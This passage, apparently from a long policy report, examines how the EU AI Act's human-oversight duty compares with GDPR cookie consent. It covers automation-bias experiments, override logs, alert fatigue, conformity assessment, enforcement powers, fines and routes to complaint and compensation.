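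Spain's guideline shows that a regulator can ask for a behavioural test before a perfect method exists. It is not a basis for predicting the European standard, which 34 national standards bodies have to agree on. But Spanish providers that build the mode now would have an advantage if the standard's testing clause turns out to be strict, and Spanish officials already have a proposal to offer if it isn't.

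### Who sits on the committee

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about JTC 21 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU's institutions. The group argued that a few large companies dominated the committee, and it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the minutes.

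The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. It relied on a spring 2025 survey that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered, and ETUC cautions that the answers may not represent the whole committee. If 74 of the 146, a bare majority, came from outside industry and everyone who did not answer worked for a company, the outside share would be only 38%. An "independent" expert may be a consultant with clients in the industry. Headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because drafting takes months of work and companies can pay for it.

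The critics cannot prove their case from public information either, because the committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. The Commission has no official statistics. It considers a central role for industry reasonable because companies have the technical knowledge and will use the standards.

Four organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions also take part, with EU funding. Small Business Standards leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The trade union confederation ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. It has a direct interest in human oversight, since many overseers will be employees whose workload and authority depend on the rules. But it receives an average of €366,000 a year from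 the EU for all its work on standards, of which AI is only a part. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists three experts whom an EU programme supports to work on the oversight draft, two of them as convenors.

This group is broader than the one behind the advertising industry's consent framework. The Commission has also already used its power to reject a standard, telling the committee that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard on AI management, was unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk differs from the Act's. The failed vote on the first draft of EN 18286 is further evidence that the process can stop a weak text.

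Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge the process. Working documents stay within the standards bodies, and a code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what without consent. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for minutes and affiliations, the Commission answered that it did not hold them, although several of its officials can open the committee's folders. The public enquiry let people read and comment on a nearly finished draft, but they could not learn from it whether somebody had proposed a pass mark for the automation bias test, or who had opposed it.

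In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on this point. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards but has not ruled on access to minutes or lists of participants. The Commission holds that earlier documents have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

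The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review of finished standards was meaningful. Anjinho still encouraged it to press the bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. The announcement two days later was headlined *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to comply, and changes to the procedure may come too late for a draft that has already been through the enquiry stage.

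A cited standard forms part of EU law, so the Commission accepts that it must disclose the text on request. If this standard were cited, an overseer or a rejected applicant could find out what the testing clause requires. Citation would also make the standard harder to change. Only member states and the European Parliament could formally object, and the Commission would then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

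## Whether overseers catch a system's mistakes

It is reasonable to expect more of overseers than of website visitors who click "accept" without reading, because checking a system's output is an overseer's job and many overseers will have years of experience in lending, recruitment or medicine. Researchers test that expectation by giving people wrong or biased recommendations and observing what they do.

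### Hiring and lending with biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports the experiment closest to the situation in Article 14. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran it for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service.

In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of job and loan applicants. To simulate a job, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To simulate a loan, they received 100 tokens, which grew to 300, and decided how many to give back. The researchers used the results to train two versions of a recommendation system. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality. The "generic" version used both, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

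That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals ignored much of the advice. Even when the system graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the generic version still affected who they chose. Professionals working alone favoured women, while those using the generic version favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair version removed the preference for women but did not reduce the nationality bias. People followed the two versions about equally often.

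An overseer can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion (a reluctance to follow software even when it performs better) rather than automation bias. The warning about discrimination did not prevent the shift against women, but the experiment had no unwarned group, so it can't show whether the warning reduced the shift.

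No real job or mortgage was at stake, and most participants would have earned more by following either version than they did by making their own choices. The experiment so measures whether people prevent discrimination, which is one purpose of Article 14, but not whether they notice inaccurate predictions. In interviews, 13 of the professionals tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the system and feedback on how their decisions turned out. A longer account of the study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and biases.

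People followed biased advice much more closely in an experiment at the University of Washington. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants saw simulated AI recommendations that favoured some racial groups, then chose three of five candidates to interview, and that four of the five were equally qualified. According to *BiasLab* (2026), participants selected the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, but without recommendations they chose candidates from each group at equal rates. This may differ from the European result because a recruiter has no obvious reason to disagree with the system when candidates are equally qualified.

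### Wrong advice in medicine and the military

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Most experiments test only whether people follow wrong advice, because that test is easier to set up.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification on their own, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. But the cadets had no similar advantage in accepting correct advice, so they may have been more stubborn rather than better at telling good advice from bad.

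Doctors did worse in two studies where they saw the advice while they were still deciding. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

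| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The physicians had been trained in AI and were free to ignore its advice. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, those who received error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those whose advice contained errors scored 14 percentage points lower. The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so the gap includes any benefit the other group got from correct advice, though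 the newsletter presents it as the effect of using AI.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

Results from real clinics may be less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no statistically detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment and those of physicians who had not. This is good evidence that the physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale, but it does not show what they would have done with a wrong one.

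### When a person improves on the system

An overseer can make mistakes and still be worth having. To find out how often people improve on an AI system, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They report the size of each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

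People working with AI performed better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 171 results that also included the AI system alone, the combination performed worse than the better of the person and the system (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage. Still, the pattern matches the team's earlier analysis, which used almost entirely different experiments.

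That earlier analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), covered 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI system's input, much as a loan officer would. When people were better than the system at the task, adding them produced better results than either achieved alone (g = 0.46). When the system was better, adding a person made the results worse than the system's own (g = −0.54). One of the experiments used the same set-up for different tasks:

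| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. If so, overseers will add less as AI systems improve, unless they know something the system does not. Better systems can also make people less careful. In a 2022 experiment by Dell'Acqua, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), recruiters with high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with deliberately imperfect AI.

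Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is not quite the same as improving average accuracy. An overseer who prevents one disastrous decision might be worth having despite making several small mistakes. The averages also hide large differences between experiments. Still, they give a deployer good reason to check whether its overseers reduce errors at all.

Explanations from the system are a popular remedy, but the evidence for them is mixed. The 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference. The 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, although the experiments also differed in other ways. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests that explanations can increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task from scratch. For example, a reviewer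 can check a payslip if a lending system gives "recorded income of €1,200" as its reason, but has nothing to check if the system gives only "overall risk profile".

### Ben Green's objection

Before most of this evidence existed, Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, reviewed 41 policies and argued in 2022 that people generally cannot do what oversight rules require of them. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's warning that the policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green also thought the policies did harm, because an agency could adopt a flawed algorithm and then blame the human reviewer when something went wrong. Green wanted agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they rely on it.

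Later experiments support much of Green's argument, particularly the finding that experienced professionals follow wrong advice. But Green's pessimism goes too far if it means overseers never help, since people improved on the system's results at tasks they were good at. Green's demand for evidence is therefore more convincing than a general rejection of human oversight.

### An override log that looks like active oversight

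Suppose a lending system makes 1,000 recommendations to approve or refuse a loan, and 50 are wrong. The overseer corrects 20 of the 50, misses the other 30, and wrongly overrides 38 of the 950 correct recommendations. The bank ends up with 30 + 38 = 68 wrong decisions, 18 more than if nobody had intervened. But its log contains 58 overrides, so an auditor would see an overseer who regularly disagrees with the system.

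The same number of overrides could come from overseers of very different quality:

| Overseer | Overrides | Errors corrected | Errors added | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 58 | 45 | 13 | 18 |
| The one in the example | 58 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| Someone overriding at random | 58 | about 3 | about 55 | about 102 |

In general, oversight reduces the number of errors only if:

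share of wrong recommendations corrected × system's error rate > share of right recommendations overridden × (1 − system's error rate)

In the example, the left side is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.020 and the right side is 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038. When a system is right 95% of the time, even a small tendency to override correct recommendations can add more errors than the overseer removes. The same person would be useful with a worse system. If 200 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the overseer would correct 80 and spoil 32 of the other 800, which would reduce the errors to 152.

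Some errors are more serious than others. If the 20 corrections prevented people from losing their homes and the 38 new errors delayed small loans by a day, the overseer was worth having. The log does not record how serious each error was either.

The Dutch authority and the EDPS suggest testing overseers with planted errors, which would supply part of the missing information. Suppose the bank inserts files with known errors and the overseer catches 40% of them. A senior colleague also re-examines the 58 overrides and finds that 20 were justified. If the planted errors were about as hard to spot as the real ones, those 20 are about 40% of the system's errors. The bank can then estimate that the system made about 50 errors and the overseer missed about 30, which it could not have learned from the log.

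The estimate depends heavily on how obvious the planted errors are. If the overseer catches 80% of them, the same calculation puts the total at 25 real errors, with only five missed. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, cites evidence that planted defects can overstate how many real ones people find, and research showing that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Adding 50 planted errors to the example would nearly double the share of wrong recommendations, from 5% to 9.5%, and could make the overseer more alert than usual. A bank could limit this effect by spreading a few planted files over several months.

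### Alert fatigue in hospitals

Hospital prescribing software warns doctors and nurses about possible dangers, such as two drugs that interact, and hospitals have long logged when staff override these warnings. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study in which staff overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-interaction alerts, depending on the healthcare system, with a median of 87%. Another study it cites found that staff paid less attention to each alert when there were more alerts per patient visit. When people get so many warnings that they dismiss them from habit, they have what is known as alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that they can then overlook the alerts that matter.

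Override rates alone are weak evidence of alert fatigue. At one large hospital, staff received an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, and a later review classed 92% as clinically insignificant. A doctor who read every alert with perfect judgement would have dismissed about 44 of the 48. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* also notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a sound clinical decision.

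Evidence on workload makes fatigue more plausible. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of nurses in British hospitals. Those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports, and busier wards may differ in other ways. But together with the finding on attention, it suggests that professional training does not protect people from the effects of constant interruption.

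Fatigue makes hospital staff reject the software's output, while a tired loan officer would probably accept it. Both are likely to do whatever lets them return to their work fastest.

### A duty to be aware

Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. Awareness alone may not reduce the bias, but giving overseers fewer cases may do so even if they are no more aware of it.

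The division of responsibility is also awkward. The awareness duty falls on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. But automation bias occurs among the deployer's staff, and the deployer controls some of its causes, including workload, training and the working environment. If a bank's reviewer approves a string of bad refusals, the provider can point to its warning and the bank can blame the screen design. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26, which requires deployers to assign competent and trained people, should also oblige them to address automation bias. That reading is sensible, but a deployer could dispute it because the article does not mention the bias.

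Proving a violation would be difficult. One wrong decision is not enough, because careful people also make mistakes, and re-creating the overseer's work as an experiment would probably cost too much for a court case. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine the working conditions and records. Time stamps might show that a reviewer approved 300 refusals in an hour.

Sometimes people will disagree about what the right decision was. In one of their examples, a provider considers its hiring system fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. The system selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, a ratio of 75%, which is below the provider's threshold. The overseer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not simply adopt that threshold. If the overseer does not intervene, it is hard to tell whether automation bias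 was the reason.

A provider worried about the awareness duty might also overcorrect by designing its system to encourage doubt, and overseers would then reject more correct outputs, like the 38 in the worked example. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the harm would fall on deployers and the people affected by the decisions.

Laux and Ruschemeier's objection to relying on awareness is persuasive, although few experiments isolate the effect of awareness. The professionals who knew that the generic system could discriminate still shifted towards its preferences, and training in AI did not prevent physicians from following wrong advice. Laux and Ruschemeier want harmonised standards to refer to the latest research, so that providers and deployers would have to update their methods. In their preprint, they suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but they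 doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require anything so expensive.

### What checklists and tests cost

The cost of a test depends on what it has to prove. Langer and colleagues contrast cheap checklists with expensive empirical tests. One demanding study they describe would compare several ways of explaining a system's output and measure which one helps overseers most. Organisations would also have to decide whether to test again after each software update or change of staff.

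Checklists can grow without limit. An organisation can list the overseer's training, then the skills the training should cover, then the maximum length of a shift. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) provides a checklist for hiring software. One item is whether the interface is "designed to support effective oversight and reduce automation bias". This question can help a designer improve the product, but an auditor learns little from the answer because a provider can hardly say no. Another item, whether more than one person reviews each case, is much easier to verify.

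Other fields are moving towards testing human oversight. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI in drug development, treats human review as a control that can fail and calls for direct evaluation of its timing and effectiveness.

A basic test may take less staff time than people in the debate suggest. Suppose a bank has ten reviewers and plants 200 files with known errors in their ordinary work over a year. At ten minutes per file, the reviewers would spend about 33 hours in total, or a little over three hours each. Preparing realistic files and keeping them out of real decisions would take additional time, but a large bank could spare it. A company with one overseer would need all 33 hours from that person and might have to accept a smaller, less precise test.

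Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for example by requiring a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a poorly written checklist may give a clear but wrong result, so this rule would miss some of the worst cases. It would be better to use checklists for features such as stop buttons and always include a small test of whether overseers notice planted mistakes. The European standard's short clause on testing for automation bias will determine whether such a test is required.

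### What makes overseers better

Some of the best evidence concerns interface design. The research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that people rely less on wrong advice if they must decide before they see the system's recommendation. This may partly explain why the cadets and the public, who had already given their own answers, rarely switched to wrong ones. But the person then has to do the whole task, which removes much of the time the system saves. A bank could use the method on only a random sample of applications.

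Small obstacles also affect whether people correct mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A provider that lets overseers approve an output with one click but makes them fill in a form to override it is using the same technique as a cookie banner with a hidden "reject" button.

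Lower workloads probably also help. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it to issue 75% fewer, and staff accepted the new version more readily. The review that describes the case does not report whether patients suffered fewer drug errors, which would be the more important result. For hiring, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists large numbers of applicants and limited review time among the reasons a system's faults may go undetected.

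The evidence on training is less consistent. Experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar advantage for more senior trainees in breast imaging, though it had only 20 participants. In both studies, the advantage came from knowing the medical task. General training about AI did not protect the physicians in Pakistan. A deployer would therefore probably gain more by choosing overseers who can do the work without the system than by training inexperienced staff about automation bias.

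Dividing tasks between people and AI may help more than improving how people review the AI's output. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task. A lending system could check the figures, for example, while an employee assesses circumstances the figures do not cover. The finding is a correlation, and experiments that divide the work this way are still a small part of the evidence.

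### Overseer error and consent fatigue

Overseers and website visitors are both repeatedly asked to make a judgement, and both tend to choose the easiest answer. The designers of the screen largely decide which answer is easiest. The comparison fits an overseer who approves hundreds of similar cases a day better than an engineer who watches one machine and rarely has to intervene.

The difference between a website visitor's role and an overseer's should favour oversight. A consent banner interrupts a visitor who wants to read an article. Checking the output is the overseer's task, so an employer can allow time for it and change how the work is organised. Employers can also select and train overseers, while no website can require its visitors to understand online advertising before they respond to the banner.

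Accountability is a less certain advantage. An overseer may have to justify a decision to a manager, while website visitors don't have to explain why they clicked "accept". But in the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer. If the employer mainly wants speed, this accountability could make an overseer less willing to stop and disagree with the system.

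The clearest difference between oversight and consent is that a deployer can often measure whether an overseer was right. A bank, for example, can plant an application with the wrong income and see whether its reviewer notices. Many ordinary errors in data and prediction can be tested this way, though disputes about fairness are harder to test. A website cannot check consent like this, because only the visitor can say whether they wanted to accept tracking.

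## Who gains, who checks and who can complain under each law

A deployer can measure whether its overseers catch an AI system's mistakes, but it will do so only if it benefits from knowing or someone else demands it. Similarly, many website owners fixed their consent banners under the GDPR only once outsiders could see the faults and make it expensive to leave them in place. The AI Act changes both the financial incentives and what outsiders can see.

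### Who gains from a quick review

Websites earned more from advertising each time a visitor clicked "accept" on a cookie banner, so they profited immediately from designs that steered visitors towards accepting. A provider of a high-risk AI system earns nothing extra when an overseer misses an error, but many of the deployers who buy these systems want to save staff time. A lending system that makes reviewers open the applicant's file before they approve a score therefore has to compete with one that lets them clear the queue in an hour. Consent vendors similarly competed for customers by promising website owners more consent.

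A deployer saves wages when review is quick, although careless review can cost it money. Suppose a bank's reviewer costs €30 an hour, so a one-minute review costs €0.50 and a ten-minute review €5. If the longer review corrects two more decisions in every 100, the bank pays an extra €450, or €225 per correction. That is worth paying if the error was a €10,000 loan to someone who would not have repaid it. But if the error was refusing a €2,000 loan to a reliable borrower, the bank lost perhaps €100 in profit, which is less than the correction costs. The bank therefore has a commercial reason to catch wrong approvals but much less reason to catch wrong refusals, which harm applicants most.

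Overseers have incentives too. McClune (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *AI’s human in the loop means you*, that AI systems penalise the person who overrides them. McClune also cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people whose job is to check a machine may hand the work to a machine.

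A nominal overseer can also protect an automated system and the companies behind it when something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, compares the person nearest to the system with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because that person takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Many accounts blamed the operators, although a control-room light had misled them into thinking that an open valve was closed.

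A consent record gives a website's owner similar protection, because the owner can answer a complaint about tracking by pointing to the visitor's click. Elish's case studies show how blame can shift to an operator, but not how often it does. The AI Act partly limits this shift because its duties and fines fall on the provider and the deployer rather than on their employees, but a bank could still dismiss the reviewer and keep the system.

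### Who checks a system before it goes on sale

Before selling a high-risk AI system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at Germany's accreditation body, maps the procedures for each type of system. Some procedures involve a notified body, which is an outside assessor, usually a private company, designated by a member state.

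| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometrics in other cases | A notified body |
| Safety parts of regulated products, such as medical devices | Depends on the product law, often a notified body |

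Biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities are an exception, because a public authority takes the place of the notified body.

A provider that assesses itself must check its quality management system, technical documentation and design process, then sign a declaration of conformity and register the system in an EU database. Nobody outside the company has to try the system, or watch anyone oversee it, before the first sale. The provider also decides whether its system is high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a study of 106 AI uses in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40%.

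Under the rule on biometrics summarised in the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider of face-recognition software could do without an outside assessor if the Commission cited the draft oversight standard and those for the Act's other requirements, and the provider followed them all in full. Citing these standards would therefore reduce scrutiny before the sale as well as shift the burden of proof after it.

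The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI omnibus, confirms that adding AI to a regulated product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire an outside assessor. If the product law lets manufacturers who apply harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so, but only if they also apply standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The omnibus also moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

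The GDPR has no general approval procedure. But if a company's impact assessment shows that a high risk remains despite its safeguards, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. The AI Act has no equivalent requirement. Gauci, in *The European Union's AI Settlement*, contrasts this consultation with the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which only some deployers must complete, including public bodies and banks that score borrowers. These deployers notify the authority of the result instead of waiting for its view. However, a company can often avoid the GDPR consultation by concluding that its own safeguards are good enough.

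### Authorities and fines

Once a system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities enforce the oversight duty. They have the powers that EU law gives inspectors of toys and electrical goods. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the authorities can demand documents, enter business premises, inspect without notice and, under certain conditions, obtain a system's source code. An inspector could therefore visit a bank and time its reviewers at work.

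Many member states were slow to appoint the authorities that the AI Act requires. The deadline was 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* warns that states that missed it may face legal proceedings. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted national contact points for only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. By 17 June, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine states had designated both types of required authority, 12 had taken partial steps and six had appointed none. Germany's law still had to pass parliament.

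CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* gives a very different impression, reporting that all the member states met their duty to notify the Commission. But the law firm's count includes existing product regulators, such as Greece's recycling agency, most of which will rarely see a high-risk AI system. The Institute's count is the better guide to readiness because it tracks whether a country has formally assigned the job. By contrast, most countries already had a working data protection authority when the GDPR began to apply.

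Dividing enforcement among several authorities has some advantages. Financial supervisors, which already inspect lenders, will generally oversee banks' use of AI. In the Netherlands, a draft law gives a coordinating role to the data protection authority that wrote the detailed questions on meaningful human intervention. But recruitment agencies have no comparable supervisor, so human oversight will probably get less attention in hiring than in lending.

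The AI Act can also divide responsibility for a single system between authorities. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, but national authorities supervise other organisations that use those systems. If an employer's recruiters approve everything that such a system recommends, the AI Office would examine the interface and a national authority would examine the recruiters. The AI Office had 125 staff for all its tasks in late 2025. The rules for its investigations were still a draft in November 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

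Under Article 99 of the AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), a provider or deployer that breaches its human-oversight duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's better-known fines of up to 7% are for banned practices. The GDPR's maximum for breaches of its rules on consent, transparency and automated decisions is €20 million or 4%, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion therefore risks a fine of up to €300 million under the AI Act and €400 million under the GDPR.

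The difference is much larger for small companies, because the AI Act limits their fines to the lower of the two amounts. A firm with a turnover of €10 million can be fined at most €300,000 for poor oversight, compared with a theoretical €20 million under the GDPR. Each country also decides whether its public bodies can be fined under the AI Act. The maximum fine is unlikely to decide how organisations behave, since Denmark's cookie banners improved without any recorded fines.

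It may also be unclear what a deployer can be fined for. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers to specify oversight measures but does not require deployers to carry them out. This is probably overstated, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe those measures. A deployer could still argue that a general duty to follow instructions does not require it to hire more reviewers.

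### What outsiders can see

The privacy group noyb could use an ordinary browser to find faulty cookie banners on hundreds of websites, but nobody outside a bank can inspect the bank's human oversight of AI in the same way. A rejected applicant can't tell from the letter how long the reviewer spent on the file.

Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that regulators are hardly better placed, because they can observe that a bank assigned and trained someone but not whether that person could overturn a wrong output. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, proposes contracts in which providers promise to pay if the human backup fails. That part of the argument depends on a mathematical model of how courts treat such promises. Bauer also overlooks how much an authority could learn by measuring responses to planted errors.

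Ordinary logs are a poor substitute for such a test. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, points out that a log of actions shows what a system did and when, but not whether a person could have intervened. For that, the record must also show who had the authority to stop the action and how long they had to do it. Suppose a log shows that a system recommended a refusal at 10:00:00 and sent the letter at 10:00:04. If the overseer's screen took six seconds to load, the overseer could not have stopped the letter, but an auditor could not learn this from the log. Janssen, a consultant, has planned an experiment on such records but not yet reported results, though the argument does not depend on them.

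Overseers are the best witnesses to how oversight is carried out. A reviewer knows how many files arrive each hour and what happens to colleagues who disagree with the system. EU law protects employees who report breaches of the Act, so a reviewer could tell the authority that the bank allows one minute per case. Enforcing the rules on cookie banners never depended on insiders in this way. The authority could learn more from one credible report than from many rejection letters, but the reviewer who makes it risks their position at work.

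All 27 member states have also named bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities. These bodies can obtain a high-risk system's documentation and, if that is not enough, ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. An equality body could use these powers to find out whether a hiring system disadvantages older applicants. However, the test would cover the system and not necessarily the people who oversee it.

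### Complaints, explanations and compensation

Article 85 of the AI Act allows any person or organisation to complain to a market surveillance authority. A group like noyb could complain in its own name, without finding a rejected applicant to represent. But the authority need only take the complaint into account in its surveillance work. Complaining is harder under the GDPR, but the authority must investigate the complaint to an appropriate extent and report back, and the complainant can go to court if it does not.

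Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A company might avoid the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer, but it cannot avoid Article 86 this way, because the right also covers decisions in which a human took part. The right applies to most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, but not to AI in regulated products.

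Comparing many explanations might reveal careless reviews that a single explanation seldom would. If 300 people turned down by the same bank each asked for an explanation and received nearly identical text, a campaign group would have reason to ask what the reviewers had contributed. A careful bank using a standard template could also send nearly identical letters, so the similarity would justify an inspection but prove little by itself.

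Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws that approved organisations can enforce in court through collective actions for consumers. Someone who applies for a personal loan is a consumer, but a job applicant usually is not. National law may allow broader actions, as with the Dutch claim on behalf of Uber drivers.

The Act itself gives nobody a right to compensation, whereas the GDPR gives one to people harmed by a breach of its rules. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made claims easier under national law and given claimants a direct way to challenge poor oversight. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, including where a deployer had failed to monitor a system as instructed, courts could also have presumed that the company's fault caused the harmful output.

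According to Bauer, the Commission dropped the AI liability proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and nothing has replaced it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has accused the Commission of neglecting AI liability. Other members want to add liability rules to the Act.

The new Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer pay for harm from a defect even if nobody was at fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. But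 the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not lost income or discrimination. It also applies mainly to manufacturers, so it generally does not cover an employer or hospital that overworks its reviewers.

| Person affected | Complaint under the AI Act | Explanation under the AI Act | EU collective action | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wrongly refused a personal loan | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
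| Someone wrongly rejected for a job | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No |
| A patient whom a faulty AI insulin pump injures | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The financial threat is therefore strongest for AI in physical products. In hiring and lending, where a quick review saves the most wages, the threat will come mainly from regulators and from claims under older data protection and discrimination laws.

### Product-safety law as a rival precedent

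The GDPR may be the wrong law to compare with the AI Act. The AI Act borrows standards, declarations of conformity and market surveillance from product-safety law, and Gauci considers it closer to product certification than to a charter of rights. Product-safety law has a mixed record, with cigarette-lighter safety among its successes.

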